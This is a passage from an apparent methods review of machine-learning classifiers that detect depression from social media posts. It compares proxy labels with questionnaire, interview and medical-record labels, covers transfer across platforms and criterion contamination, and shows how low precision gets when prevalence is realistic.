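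#### What the masked posts add

Hassan also replaced the words in posts with their parts of speech. The style classifier's macro-F1 barely changed on Dreaddit (0.739 to 0.734) and fell from 0.701 to 0.666 on Twitter-gold. Hassan takes this as evidence that the classifier does not depend mainly on vocabulary.

However, on Dreaddit the classifier did just as well (0.742) when Hassan scrambled the parts of speech, a control meant to destroy the signal. Something that survives both treatments, perhaps the length of a post or its overall mix of nouns and verbs, may account for much of that score. Scrambling did lower the score on Twitter-gold, to 0.621.

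#### A model trained on neither label

Hassan's tests of an existing language model are easier to interpret. Hassan gave LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, three worked examples instead of training it. The model reached a macro-F1 of 0.800 on Twitter-gold but only 0.522 on Twitter-auto, where it found 20% of the positives.

We would expect roughly this result if most tweets by people with a diagnosis express no distress. MentalBERT, a language model with extra training on mental health posts, showed a similar gap, scoring 0.715 on Twitter-gold and 0.418 on Twitter-auto. The two labels plainly differ, but the study can't establish that style helps predict one and vocabulary the other.

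### Transfer between platforms

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users and tested them across several platforms. They found that classifiers trained on one platform performed substantially worse on another. They also identified unreliable confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works.

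*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) lists several factors that the earlier team investigated, including sample size, the proportion of positives, differences in when people wrote the posts, and bias from relying on people who disclose a diagnosis.

The datasets for the 2020 project also differ in labelling as well as platform. Harrigian and colleagues' code page lists two from Twitter and three from Reddit, including RSDD, SMHD and the one by Wolohan and colleagues. RSDD and SMHD rely on stated diagnoses, whereas Wolohan and colleagues relied on threads in r/depression. Moving a classifier from Twitter to one of these Reddit datasets can therefore change both the platform and the labelling rule.

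Newer models have not removed the problem. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports that MentalBERT performed best of the models compared, with an F1 of 0.918, but that performance consistently dropped when models were tested across platforms. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, pooled results from many studies and concluded that performance depends as much on the platform and the source of the labels as on model size.

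### Limiting a classifier to symptoms

If classifiers transfer badly because they learn shortcuts, giving them less freedom might help. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by restricting a model to the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 questionnaire. They built it in four steps:

1. They wrote search patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and applied them to posts from 127 mental health forums and from SMHD.
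2. They removed four common kinds of false match: cheerful posts, hypothetical statements, negations and posts about other people.
3. They trained one classifier for each symptom, using the remaining posts as positives.
4. They fixed these nine classifiers and trained a second model to recognise depressed users from the symptom scores of their posts. The second model never saw the posts themselves.

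The researchers made some of the negatives in step 3 by changing "I" to a word such as "she" in positives. This teaches a classifier to distinguish the writer's symptoms from someone else's. Leaving these negatives out lowered the average F1 for detecting symptoms by about 0.06.

On 900 examples labelled by hand, F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. Many errors came from sentences like "I can't concentrate on that movie", which use the wording of a symptom to talk about something specific.

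For the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used three Reddit datasets with different labelling rules. RSDD and eRisk2018 both rely on self-reported diagnoses, but only RSDD removes posts from mental health forums. The third dataset is a rebuilt version of Wolohan and colleagues' data, with members of r/depression as positives and users of r/AskReddit as controls. The comparison model was BERT, which had access to the full text.

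| Tested on | Trained on | BERT, F1 | Symptom scores, F1 | BERT, AUC | Symptom scores, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| RSDD | eRisk2018 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| RSDD | Wolohan | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| eRisk2018 | eRisk2018 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| eRisk2018 | RSDD | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| eRisk2018 | Wolohan | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
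| Wolohan | Wolohan | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Wolohan | RSDD | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Wolohan | eRisk2018 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

BERT scored higher than the model limited to symptom scores in all three tests on the kind of data it was trained on, with an average F1 of 0.69 compared with 0.55. In the six tests on a different kind of data, the symptom model scored higher, with an average of 0.43 compared with 0.36.

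Most of that advantage comes from the two transfers from Wolohan and colleagues' data. Without them, the averages are 0.46 and 0.44. BERT separated members of r/depression from users of r/AskReddit almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but much of what it learned did not help it find people with a self-reported diagnosis in RSDD. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the AskReddit controls let it use topic or style as a shortcut.

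BERT's worst F1, 0.15, came from training on Wolohan and colleagues' data and testing on eRisk2018, and it has a partly different explanation. BERT still ranked depressed users well above most controls, with an AUC of 0.84, so the main problem was probably its threshold for flagging someone. Depressed users make up 12.5% of eRisk2018. If the test set had the same share, flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.22, and BERT found at most about 19% of the depressed users, unless its flags were less accurate than random ones. Researchers could adjust the threshold with a small labelled sample from the new data.

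#### One extra score

The symptom model's nine classifiers were trained on many posts from mental health forums, but BERT was not. That extra training, rather than the restriction to symptoms, could explain why the symptom model transferred better.

A third model helps distinguish between the two explanations. Nguyen and colleagues kept the nine symptom classifiers but added a tenth score that could learn anything useful from the training data. This raised F1 on Wolohan and colleagues' data from 0.64 to 0.79. When the same model was tested on RSDD, its F1 was 0.21, compared with 0.35 for the model without the tenth score.

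Both models had the same extra training, so the loss must come from the freedom added by the tenth score. But the tenth score improved a model trained on RSDD and tested on eRisk2018, from 0.43 to 0.49. This freedom seems to hurt performance most when the training data contain a strong shortcut.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the posts by one depressed eRisk2018 user that most affected the predictions of three models trained on Wolohan and colleagues' data. The symptom model relied on posts about low self-esteem, exhaustion and wanting life to end. BERT and the model with the tenth score relied on a post about loneliness and boredom and another about being afraid of life after college. All three models labelled the user correctly, so test scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

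#### Posts from before the diagnosis

Researchers can also limit shortcuts by changing the training posts instead of the model. Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023) noticed that models tend to learn features of open discussion about mental health. In *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, they therefore trained classifiers only on posts users wrote before their diagnosis, and tested them on people labelled by a survey. Many types of classifier did better with this training data.

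### Symptom labels from a psychologist

Nguyen and colleagues trained their symptom classifiers on search patterns, themselves a kind of proxy label. Annotators with clinical training can label symptoms more carefully.

*ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,484 Reddit posts that a licensed psychologist labelled for the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. The posts came from an earlier collection, in which three experts had labelled sentences for the symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire. The psychologist read each full post with the earlier labels visible, marked sentences that supported or contradicted a DSM-5 symptom, and wrote a short reason for every decision.

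Depressed mood (328 occurrences) and worthlessness (311) are the most common symptoms. Changes in movement (35) and appetite (44) are rare. The psychologist found no DSM-5 symptom in 392 posts, or 26%.

These 392 posts could be valuable negatives, because they had entered the collection as possible evidence of depression. But they differ from the other posts in two obvious ways, and a classifier could use either as a shortcut. In their topic analysis, Bao and colleagues found names and words from games and fandoms in the posts without symptoms, and words such as "feel", "life" and "want" in the others. "I", "me" and similar words also made up 52% of personal pronouns in the posts without symptoms, compared with 63% to 70% in the posts with symptoms, depending on the symptom.

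Predicting the symptoms is hard. Bao and colleagues' best model, a small version of LLaMA 3.2 that they trained on the dataset, had a macro-F1 of 0.49.

#### From Reddit to Twitter

In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, researchers trained a classifier on ReDSM5 and applied it to about 1.28 million tweets from 792 users. They wanted to compare depressive language in people who reported ADHD and people who reported autism.

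They trained the classifier only on sentences that contained a symptom, leaving 1,379 after they removed the negatives and merged duplicates. On held-out sentences of the same kind, it had a macro-F1 of 0.90. This is much higher than the 0.49 in the original paper, but the tasks are not comparable, because every sentence given to the new classifier contained a symptom and it only had to identify which symptoms were present.

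Most tweets describe no depressive symptoms. The researchers planned to remove these tweets with a separate filter, but their first filter let almost everything through, and the classifier gave many of these tweets high scores. In two samples of 75 tweets, the whole system's precision was 0.13 and 0.09, so about nine in ten of the tweets it flagged contained no language about depressive symptoms.

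The researchers replaced the filter with a two-stage one that used Qwen3-8B. They also raised the threshold score a tweet needed for each symptom from t to t + 0.9(1 − t). For depressed mood, the threshold rose from 0.825 to 0.983.

| System | Sample | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Original | 2 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Improved | 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
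| Improved | 2 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The classifier's ability to tell symptoms apart transferred much better. Among tweets that contained a symptom, micro-F1 was 0.71 with the original thresholds, compared with 0.90 on Reddit. For 40 of the 50 tweets with symptoms, the classifier gave its highest score to a symptom that was present.

The classifier had therefore learned something from the psychologist's labels that remained useful on another platform. It failed at the decision that its training data had left out. Training on symptom labels still requires realistic negative examples, including jokes, ordinary complaints and posts about other people's symptoms.

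The improved F1 scores are uncertain. Their 95% intervals run from 0.33 to 0.78 in the first sample and from 0.46 to 0.84 in the second, and the researchers had also used these tweets to choose their settings. The correct labels were hard to establish too. One researcher and a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the tweets separately and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.28). The researcher had often marked tweets as symptomatic because of their emotional tone or because they described someone else, although the written rules excluded both. The same researcher then settled the 71 disagreements, siding with the model in 47 of them.

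### How to read a failed transfer

A classifier may do badly on new data because the labels are of a different kind, but also because the platform, period or topic has changed.

*MATCHA* compares word use on Weibo and Twitter for four disorders, including depression. For each disorder, word use was more similar to other disorders on the same platform than to the same disorder on the other platform. A classifier trained on one platform could therefore lose accuracy on the other, even if the labelling rules were identical. Part of the difference between platforms comes from language and culture, since one dataset is Chinese and the other English.

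Language changes over time, and so can the accuracy of a label. Harrigian and Dredze varied only the age of the tweets, keeping the platform, people and original labels the same. But someone who reported a diagnosis in 2013 may have recovered by 2018, which would make the original label out of date.

**Topic.** Sharma and Sirts (2024), in *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, studied posts from SMHD by 1,316 users with a depression diagnosis and 1,316 controls. For each topic, they subtracted the percentage of negative posts from the percentage of positive ones, then compared the two groups:

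- Animals: (28.0 − 26.0) − (19.1 − 23.9) = 6.8
- Relationships: (14.4 − 46.4) − (13.4 − 31.3) = −14.1

People in the depression group were more negative than controls about relationships but more positive about animals. A classifier that learned from relationship posts to treat negative sentiment as a sign of depression would make mistakes on posts about animals, even though the labels, platform and people were the same.

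The table shows what stayed the same between training and testing in each study. "Not matched" means the researchers did not control for the factor, so it may have changed.

| Study | Labels | Platform | Period | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirina and Çöltekin, forum posts to everyday posts | Changed | Same | Not matched | Changed |
| Hassan, Twitter comparison | Changed | Same | Not matched | Not matched |
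| Harrigian and colleagues, between platforms | Changed in some pairs | Changed | Not matched | Not matched |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Changed | Same | Not matched | Changed in some pairs |
| *Population-Level Profiling*, ReDSM5 to Twitter | Similar definitions | Changed | Not matched | Changed |
| Harrigian and Dredze | Same | Same | Changed | Not matched |

None of the studies changed the labels while holding all three other factors fixed. Nguyen and colleagues came fairly close, and their results are the best evidence here that a model trained on labels from one method can learn patterns that fail on labels from another. But their datasets also differ in how the researchers chose controls and whether they kept posts from mental health forums. These choices are part of the labelling method in a broad sense, but they also affect the topics of the posts.

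Some checks can narrow down why a model scores lower on new data. Training a second model on that data shows how high a score is realistic. Comparing the original model's AUC with its F1 shows whether it still ranks people correctly and mainly needs a new threshold. Researchers can also relabel a few hundred of the new posts by the original rule. If the original model does well against these labels, the change of labelling rule probably caused most of the drop. If it still does badly, the cause is more likely a difference in platform, period or topic.

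The cleanest solution is to label the same posts twice, and Hassan recommends a controlled experiment of this kind within one platform. Annotators could judge whether each tweet expresses distress, without knowing whether its author had reported a diagnosis. Researchers would then train one model on the annotators' labels and another on the diagnosis labels, and test each model on both sets of labels. Because both datasets would contain the same posts, differences in platform, period or topic could not explain the results.

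## Checking labels against questionnaires, interviews and medical records

A classifier can transfer well between two proxy labels and still fail to detect depression if both labels depend on people talking about it, as those of RSDD and eRisk2018 do. To find out whether a classifier detects the illness, researchers have to test it on people whose condition they established from a questionnaire, clinical interview or medical record rather than from their posts.

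### What the stronger labels measure

A questionnaire score measures the symptoms a person currently reports. The PHQ-9 asks how often nine symptoms have occurred in the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3. Thousands of people can answer it online at little cost, but a high score is not a diagnosis. In *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) also point out that memory and current mood can affect the answers.

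A label from an interview is based on a clinician's judgement. The clinician can ask follow-up questions and consider whether another condition explains the symptoms better, but still depends on what the person is willing to describe. Each label also takes a professional's time.

A medical record can cover many years, but it shows only the conditions that a health service has recorded and treated, so people who never sought help for depression look healthy in it. Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, also warn that a depression code may mean only that a patient mentioned having been depressed in the past, without any assessment or current symptoms.

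These labels can disagree about the same person. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, gave 110 people at a university both the PHQ-9 and a structured diagnostic interview in one visit. The two scores correlated at 0.58, so one explained only about a third of the variation in the other (0.58² = 0.34). Some disagreement is reasonable, because a person whose treatment has worked can correctly have both depression in their medical record and a low PHQ-9 score.

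### From 11,224 patients to 114

Over 26 months, Eichstaedt and colleagues asked patients in a Philadelphia emergency department to share their medical records and Facebook posts. Most of those they approached were not in the final sample.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Approached | 11,224 |
| Agreed to share posts and records | 2,903 |
| Matched to a medical record | 2,679 |
| Logged in to Facebook so that the researchers could collect posts | 1,175 |
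| Had a depression code and any Facebook text | 176 |
| Had written at least 500 words before the first depression code | 114 |

The 114 patients are 1% of those approached. For each patient, the researchers chose five controls without a depression code who had written at least 500 words by the same date. They excluded possible controls who took antidepressants or had certain related diagnoses, which should have reduced the number of hidden cases of depression among the controls. After they dropped one control with too little text, 569 remained.

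The classifier used words, word pairs and topics from posts written before the first depression code, and reached an AUC of 0.69. In a smaller group of 307 patients who had posted regularly, the AUC was 0.72 using posts from the last six months before the code and 0.62 using posts from a six-month period that ended three months before it. With equal numbers of patients and controls, the classifier's F1 was 0.66, about what it would get by labeling everyone depressed, but its AUC of 0.68 was better than chance.

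A classifier trained on medical records can learn who uses health services, just as one trained on self-reported diagnoses can learn who discloses them. In Eichstaedt and colleagues' study, the topic most strongly associated with a later depression code included the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". They connect this with evidence that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. Frequent visits also give doctors more chances to record depression, so the same words could help a classifier predict either who is depressed or whose depression a doctor has recorded.

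The researchers compared their classifier with screening questionnaires, using an earlier study of 1,551 elderly adults that had checked questionnaire results against insurance claims. The classifier did about as well as the questionnaires, but the two groups of patients were very different. Even a questionnaire that measured current symptoms perfectly would disagree with records that miss untreated people and include recovered ones.

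#### A dataset built with psychologists

For *Development of Depression Data Sets and a Language Model for Depression Detection*, Tumaliuan, Grepo and Jalao (2024) recruited Filipino Twitter users aged 18 to 30 through clinics and social media. Everyone completed the PHQ-9, and then a psychologist assessed them. Participants signed a consent form and downloaded their own Twitter archives, so they could decide what to share. A mental health expert was available throughout in case anyone became distressed.

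Of the 75 people who finished, 60 had depression, 12 had no mental health condition, and three had other conditions and left the study. Tumaliuan and colleagues say the groups were uneven because their experts could do only a limited number of assessments. Equal groups would have suited a user-level classifier better, but the researchers mainly wanted to label symptoms in individual tweets.

A classifier that labeled all of these 72 people depressed would be 83% accurate and have an F1 of 0.91. The dataset could give a reasonable estimate of the share of depressed people a classifier finds, but a poor estimate of its false-positive rate, because each misclassified control changes that rate by eight percentage points.

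Using existing records would avoid assessing people again, but *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) notes that privacy concerns can make such data difficult or impossible to obtain. Consent also affects who is in the sample, since people who agree to share both their posts and their medical history may differ from those who refuse, just as people who announce a diagnosis differ from those who keep it private.

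### Three proxy labels tested on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested proxy labels directly against clinical diagnoses. They studied schizophrenia, but used the same kinds of label that researchers use for depression. They collected three groups of Twitter users:

- **Affiliation:** 861 followers of a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers.
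- **Self-report:** 412 people who had tweeted that they had a diagnosis, after the researchers removed false matches by hand.
- **Checked self-report:** 153 people whose disclosure two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading it with the ten tweets before and after. They started with 635 people.

For each group, the researchers selected controls from random users who had not mentioned schizophrenia, matching them on language and on numbers of tweets, followers and accounts followed. The three groups had 539, 345 and 107 controls respectively.

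The data for the outside test came from 88 patients aged 15 to 35, whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia using a structured interview, and 55 healthy volunteers. All had donated their Facebook or Twitter archives. The researchers trained a fourth classifier on data from 80% of these people and tested all four classifiers on the other 20 patients and nine volunteers.

Each classifier's candidate features were the 500 most common words and short phrases in its training data and 50 LIWC measurements. The first three score columns show cross-validation results within each dataset, and the last three show results from the test on patients and volunteers.

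| Training labels | Accuracy, inside | F1, inside | AUC, inside | Accuracy, patient test | F1, patient test | AUC, patient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Self-report | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Checked self-report | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

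The affiliation classifier scored highest on its own data and lowest on patients. The classifier trained on clinical diagnoses had the lowest AUC on its own data, but was the only one that clearly beat chance on the patient test.

The number of people each classifier flagged weakens Ernala and colleagues' conclusion that self-reports checked by clinicians are the best of the three proxy labels.

| Training labels | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy volunteers flagged, of 9 |
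|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 12 | 7 |
| Checked self-report | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 14 | 1 |

All three classifiers trained on proxy labels flagged a larger share of the volunteers than of the patients. Checking the self-reports raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.70, but mainly because the classifier flagged 23 people instead of 19. Flagging all 29 people would have given an F1 of 0.82, higher than any classifier in the study achieved. AUC was also higher with the checked labels, but at 0.51 it was no better than guessing.

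#### What the classifiers had learned

The affiliation classifier gave positive weight to "mental health", "illness", "help" and "thanks", and negative weight to "I'm". These weights fit the followers of a support organisation, who include carers, clinicians and charities as well as patients. The classifier flagged a healthy volunteer who used the word "mental" casually, and missed a patient who swore a lot because it had learned to associate swearing with controls.

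The classifier trained on checked self-reports relied on words such as "alone", "cry" and "die". It missed a patient who mostly posted about travel and hobbies. Ernala and colleagues argue that it had learned how people write when they talk openly about schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter, which the patients in the study seldom did.

#### How much the platform matters

Besides their labels, the datasets differed in platform and privacy. The proxy classifiers were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook. Most of the patients had private accounts, whereas the people in the proxy datasets mainly posted in public.

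To justify combining the Facebook and Twitter archives, the researchers compared the language in each. On a measure with a maximum of 1, the similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, and they accepted both as evidence that the language was equivalent. Yet they treated a similarity of 0.91 between the affiliation dataset and the patients as a sign of an important difference. The two comparisons used different selections of text, but 0.84 is still weak support for ignoring which platform the text came from.

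Differences in platform use could even have raised the score of the classifier trained on clinical data. Among the patients, 83% had donated Facebook archives, compared with 58% of the volunteers. Flagging everyone who donated a Facebook archive would therefore give an AUC of about 0.62 without any information about schizophrenia.

The test was also very small, with only 29 people. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.51 runs from 0.28 to 0.74, compared with about 0.63 to 0.75 for the 683 people in Eichstaedt and colleagues' study. Even in a test this small, an AUC of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the affiliation classifier probably learned patterns that tended to rank people in the wrong order. The study cannot show how much of this came from the labels and how much from the change of platform.

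### Questionnaire scores compared with one word

Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) avoided the platform problem in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* by applying two labels to the same people. They recruited 1,450 participants, mostly through a website that pays people for small online tasks. They kept 1,006 after removing those who failed an attention check, tweeted on fewer than five days or wrote mostly in other languages.

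Participants consented to the use of their tweets and completed nine questionnaires about mental health. The researchers analysed tweets from the previous 12 months using LIWC, then trained classifiers on two definitions of depression:

- **Questionnaire:** a score above 50 on the Zung depression scale.
- **Keyword:** at least one post containing a word that begins with "depress".

A single post with the keyword was enough for a participant to be labeled, and 44% of participants had written at least one. Before training the keyword classifier, the researchers removed all tweets from any day on which the keyword appeared. The table shows results for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

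| Label | Accuracy | AUC | Recall | Others correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 83.6% | 0.83 | 76.9% | 88.9% |
| Questionnaire, all participants | 58% | 0.56 | 38% | 75% |
| Questionnaire, 476 people who wrote most | 57% | 0.57 | 52% | 63% |

The classifier was much better at predicting who had used the keyword than who had a high depression score, even though it never saw the tweets containing the keyword. Only half of the people who had used the keyword met the cut-off for depression. The published scores imply that roughly 45% of all participants met it, so people who had used the keyword were only slightly more likely to have a high score than participants overall.

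These figures imply that the two labels agreed for roughly 55% of participants, only slightly more than the 50% expected if each label were assigned by a coin toss. About 22% had used the keyword and had a high score, and about 33% had neither used the keyword nor scored high.

Part of the keyword classifier's success may come from how much people write. The keyword appeared on about 2% of the days with tweets, so people who tweeted on more days were more likely to have used it at least once. The same effect made controls hard to find for SMHD. LIWC counts words, so the classifier had some information about who wrote a lot. It could also have recognised people who discuss their feelings openly without using the keyword.

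#### A depression model that predicted anxiety better

Kelley and colleagues also trained a model to predict depression scores instead of sorting people into two groups. They kept 30% of participants for testing and measured how much of the variation in each questionnaire's scores the depression model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

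| Questionnaire | Variation explained by the depression model |
|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety | 4.1% |
| Schizotypy (traits resembling mild symptoms of schizophrenia) | 3.5% |
| Depression | 2.5% |
| Social anxiety | 2.5% |
| Eating disorders | 1.1% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1.1% |
| Apathy | 0.8% |
| Alcohol abuse | −1.2% |

The model also failed to predict impulsivity. It did slightly better on anxiety and schizotypy than on depression, so it had mostly learned signs of poor mental health in general. These conditions often occur together, so it is hard to find words specific to any one of them. When the researchers statistically removed the overlap between conditions, frequent use of "I" was most closely associated with compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts.

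Age and gender predicted depression better than the tweets did. A model using age, gender and scrambled language data explained 3.9% of the variation in depression scores. Using the real language data instead raised this only to 4.5%.

A better model might explain more of the variation, since LIWC ignores most of the context in which words appear. Half of the participants had also written fewer than about 6,400 words. For the quarter with the most data, the model explained 4.3% of the variation. The questionnaire measured symptoms at one time, while the tweets covered a year. These limits affect the questionnaire results in particular, but the keyword classifier still reached 83.6% with the same kind of language data.

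### The same pattern across studies

Phiri and colleagues pooled 36 studies of depression prediction and found that the correlation between predictions and labels varied greatly with the labelling method. The average was 0.47 in the 16 studies that used a questionnaire or formal diagnostic criteria, and 0.72 in the other 20, which relied on statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" or did not explain their labels. With equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed people, those correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.77 and 0.93.

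The gap may have other causes. Studies of private platforms such as Facebook averaged 0.37, compared with 0.67 for public ones, and the platform often determines which labels researchers can get. Phiri and colleagues compared one characteristic at a time, so they could not separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the labels. When a study tested several models, they used the best one, which probably raises both averages.

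Newer work on people with known questionnaire scores has also found weak signals. *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* (Rutter, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 210 Bluesky users and 688 Reddit users aged 50 and over. Participants completed the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts, and reported whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. The researchers scored participants' posts with a program that rates words as positive or negative.

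On Bluesky, people with a past diagnosis wrote slightly more negatively (a correlation of −0.16). On Reddit, so did people with higher PHQ-8 scores, but the association was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

Timing could explain some of this weakness. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, while the posts could date from years earlier. The diagnoses were even older, since participants were about 57 on average and had been diagnosed in their mid-thirties. Measuring symptoms repeatedly while people post would show whether a closer match in time strengthens the signal. The researchers also measured only the tone of the posts and the use of certain phrases that suggest distorted thinking, so a classifier that used the full text might do better.

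### Criterion contamination

The high scores for keyword labels are an example of criterion contamination, a problem psychologists described long before social media. It occurs when the outcome a test is meant to predict comes partly from the same information as the prediction, so some agreement between the two is guaranteed.

Li, Hussain and colleagues designed their study to measure this effect. Each of the 110 participants first gave a life-history interview about education, work, relationships, sleep, health and plans for the future. The interviewer then asked ten yes-or-no questions based on the DSM-5 criteria for depression. The number of "yes" answers was the depression score.

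The researchers gave three language models the transcripts of the two interviews separately and asked them to infer the same ten answers from each. They call the diagnostic interview the "Mirror" condition because its questions match the score the models have to predict. The table shows how the models' predictions correlated with the participants' own PHQ-9 scores when the prompt included the PHQ-9 questions.

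| Model | Diagnostic interview, with interview score | Life history, with interview score | Diagnostic interview, with PHQ-9 | Life history, with PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The models scored the diagnostic interview from the same answers that produced the original score, so the researchers treat the correlation of 0.90 as a measure of how reliably a second reader can score the same interview. The life-history result shows whether a model can recognise depression from other things a person says.

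Most of the diagnostic interview's advantage disappeared when the outcome was the PHQ-9, and the correlations in the table are nearly equal for the two interviews. Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of people's scores, were still 0.06 to 0.11 higher for the diagnostic interview, so a small advantage may remain. Neither interview could be expected to do much better than 0.58, the correlation between the actual interview score and the PHQ-9.

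The life-history interview still had some of this problem, because it also included questions about sleep, appetite and mental health. Leaving out the sleep symptom lowered the correlation by only about 0.04, and leaving out appetite hardly changed it. The models made some of their mistakes by treating past distress as current, much as a dataset can treat a ten-year-old diagnosis as a present illness.

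#### From interviews to posts

Labels taken from posts create a similar problem. Removing the keyword that determined the label only partly solves it, because a classifier can still use the person's other tweets to predict whether they used the keyword.

A rough calculation shows how little a high score on keyword labels might mean. Suppose a classifier agrees with the keyword label for a share a of people, and the keyword label agrees with the questionnaire for a share q. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, the classifier agrees with the questionnaire for a share of

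aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

In Kelley and colleagues' study, a was 0.836 and q was 0.55, which gives 0.53. A classifier that was right about the keyword for about five people in six would therefore be right about depression for little more than half. The actual figure could be higher or lower, because the two kinds of disagreement may be related.

The comparison with the interviews is limited because an interviewer asks about every symptom, while people choose what to post and may never mention how they sleep. The language models in the interview study were also given instructions rather than trained on the labels. A classifier trained on posts can learn other characteristics of people who meet the labelling rule, such as a tendency to overshare.

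The labels also differ in quality. A structured interview is a good way to assess depression, so Li, Hussain and colleagues' depression scores were sound, although their test was misleading. With keyword labels, both the scores and the test can be wrong. Deleting the posts that produced a label reduces the contamination but cannot correct the label of someone who was never depressed.

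## Deciding what the finished classifier can be used for

A classifier that is too weak to diagnose anyone may still be good enough to count posts about depression. The intended use determines which labels the training data need and how much harm a mistake can do.

| Use | Positives | Negatives | Likely error with unsuitable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting posts that report depression | Self-reports and reports about others | Awareness posts and non-health uses | A campaign day looks like a rise in illness |
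| Studying how depressed people write | People assessed close to the time of their posts | People who had the same assessment, matched on age, interests and activity | A habit of people who disclose a diagnosis passes for a sign of depression |
| Offering help to users | Posts in which authors describe their own current distress | Posts by carers and campaigners, jokes, ordinary complaints | A carer gets a message meant for a patient, and someone who never names depression gets nothing |
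| Judging individuals | People with a recent clinical diagnosis | People whom clinicians assessed and found not depressed, including some with other illnesses | The classifier marks a carer, a campaigner or a recovered patient as depressed |

The last use needs the best labels because its errors are the hardest to undo. A carer can ignore a mistaken offer of help, but may never find out that an employer has a mistaken prediction about them on file.

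### How many flagged people are depressed

Suppose a classifier is run on 10,000 users, 5% of whom are depressed. Its sensitivity (recall) and its specificity (the share of users without depression whom it leaves unflagged) are both 80%. It finds 400 of the 500 depressed users but also flags 1,900 of the other 9,500. Only 400 of the 2,300 flagged users are depressed, a precision of 17%. On a test set with equal numbers of depressed and other users, the same classifier would have a precision of 80%.

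For sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, the share of people who are depressed:

Precision = sp / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)]

A prevalence of 5% is realistic for some populations. The World Health Organization estimates that 4.7% of people in its Eastern Mediterranean Region had a depressive disorder in 2023. The official figure for the United States is much higher. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) reports 13.1% among people aged 12 and over between August 2021 and August 2023. That figure includes everyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, whether or not they had a diagnosis.

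The table applies the same classifier to 10,000 people from several populations.

| Population | Prevalence | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean Region | 4.7% | 376 | 1,906 | 16% |
| United States, aged 60 and over | 8.7% | 696 | 1,826 | 28% |
| United States, aged 12 and over | 13.1% | 1,048 | 1,738 | 38% |
| United States, females aged 12–19 | 26.5% | 2,120 | 1,470 | 59% |
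| Balanced test set | 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |

Even at the American rate, most of the people the classifier flags are not depressed. To reach 80% precision at that rate while still finding as many depressed people, it would need a specificity of 97%.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in every population. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports that the language models BERT and RoBERTa were 83 percentage points less sensitive to depression on Reddit posts than on data from Kaggle, a website that hosts public datasets.

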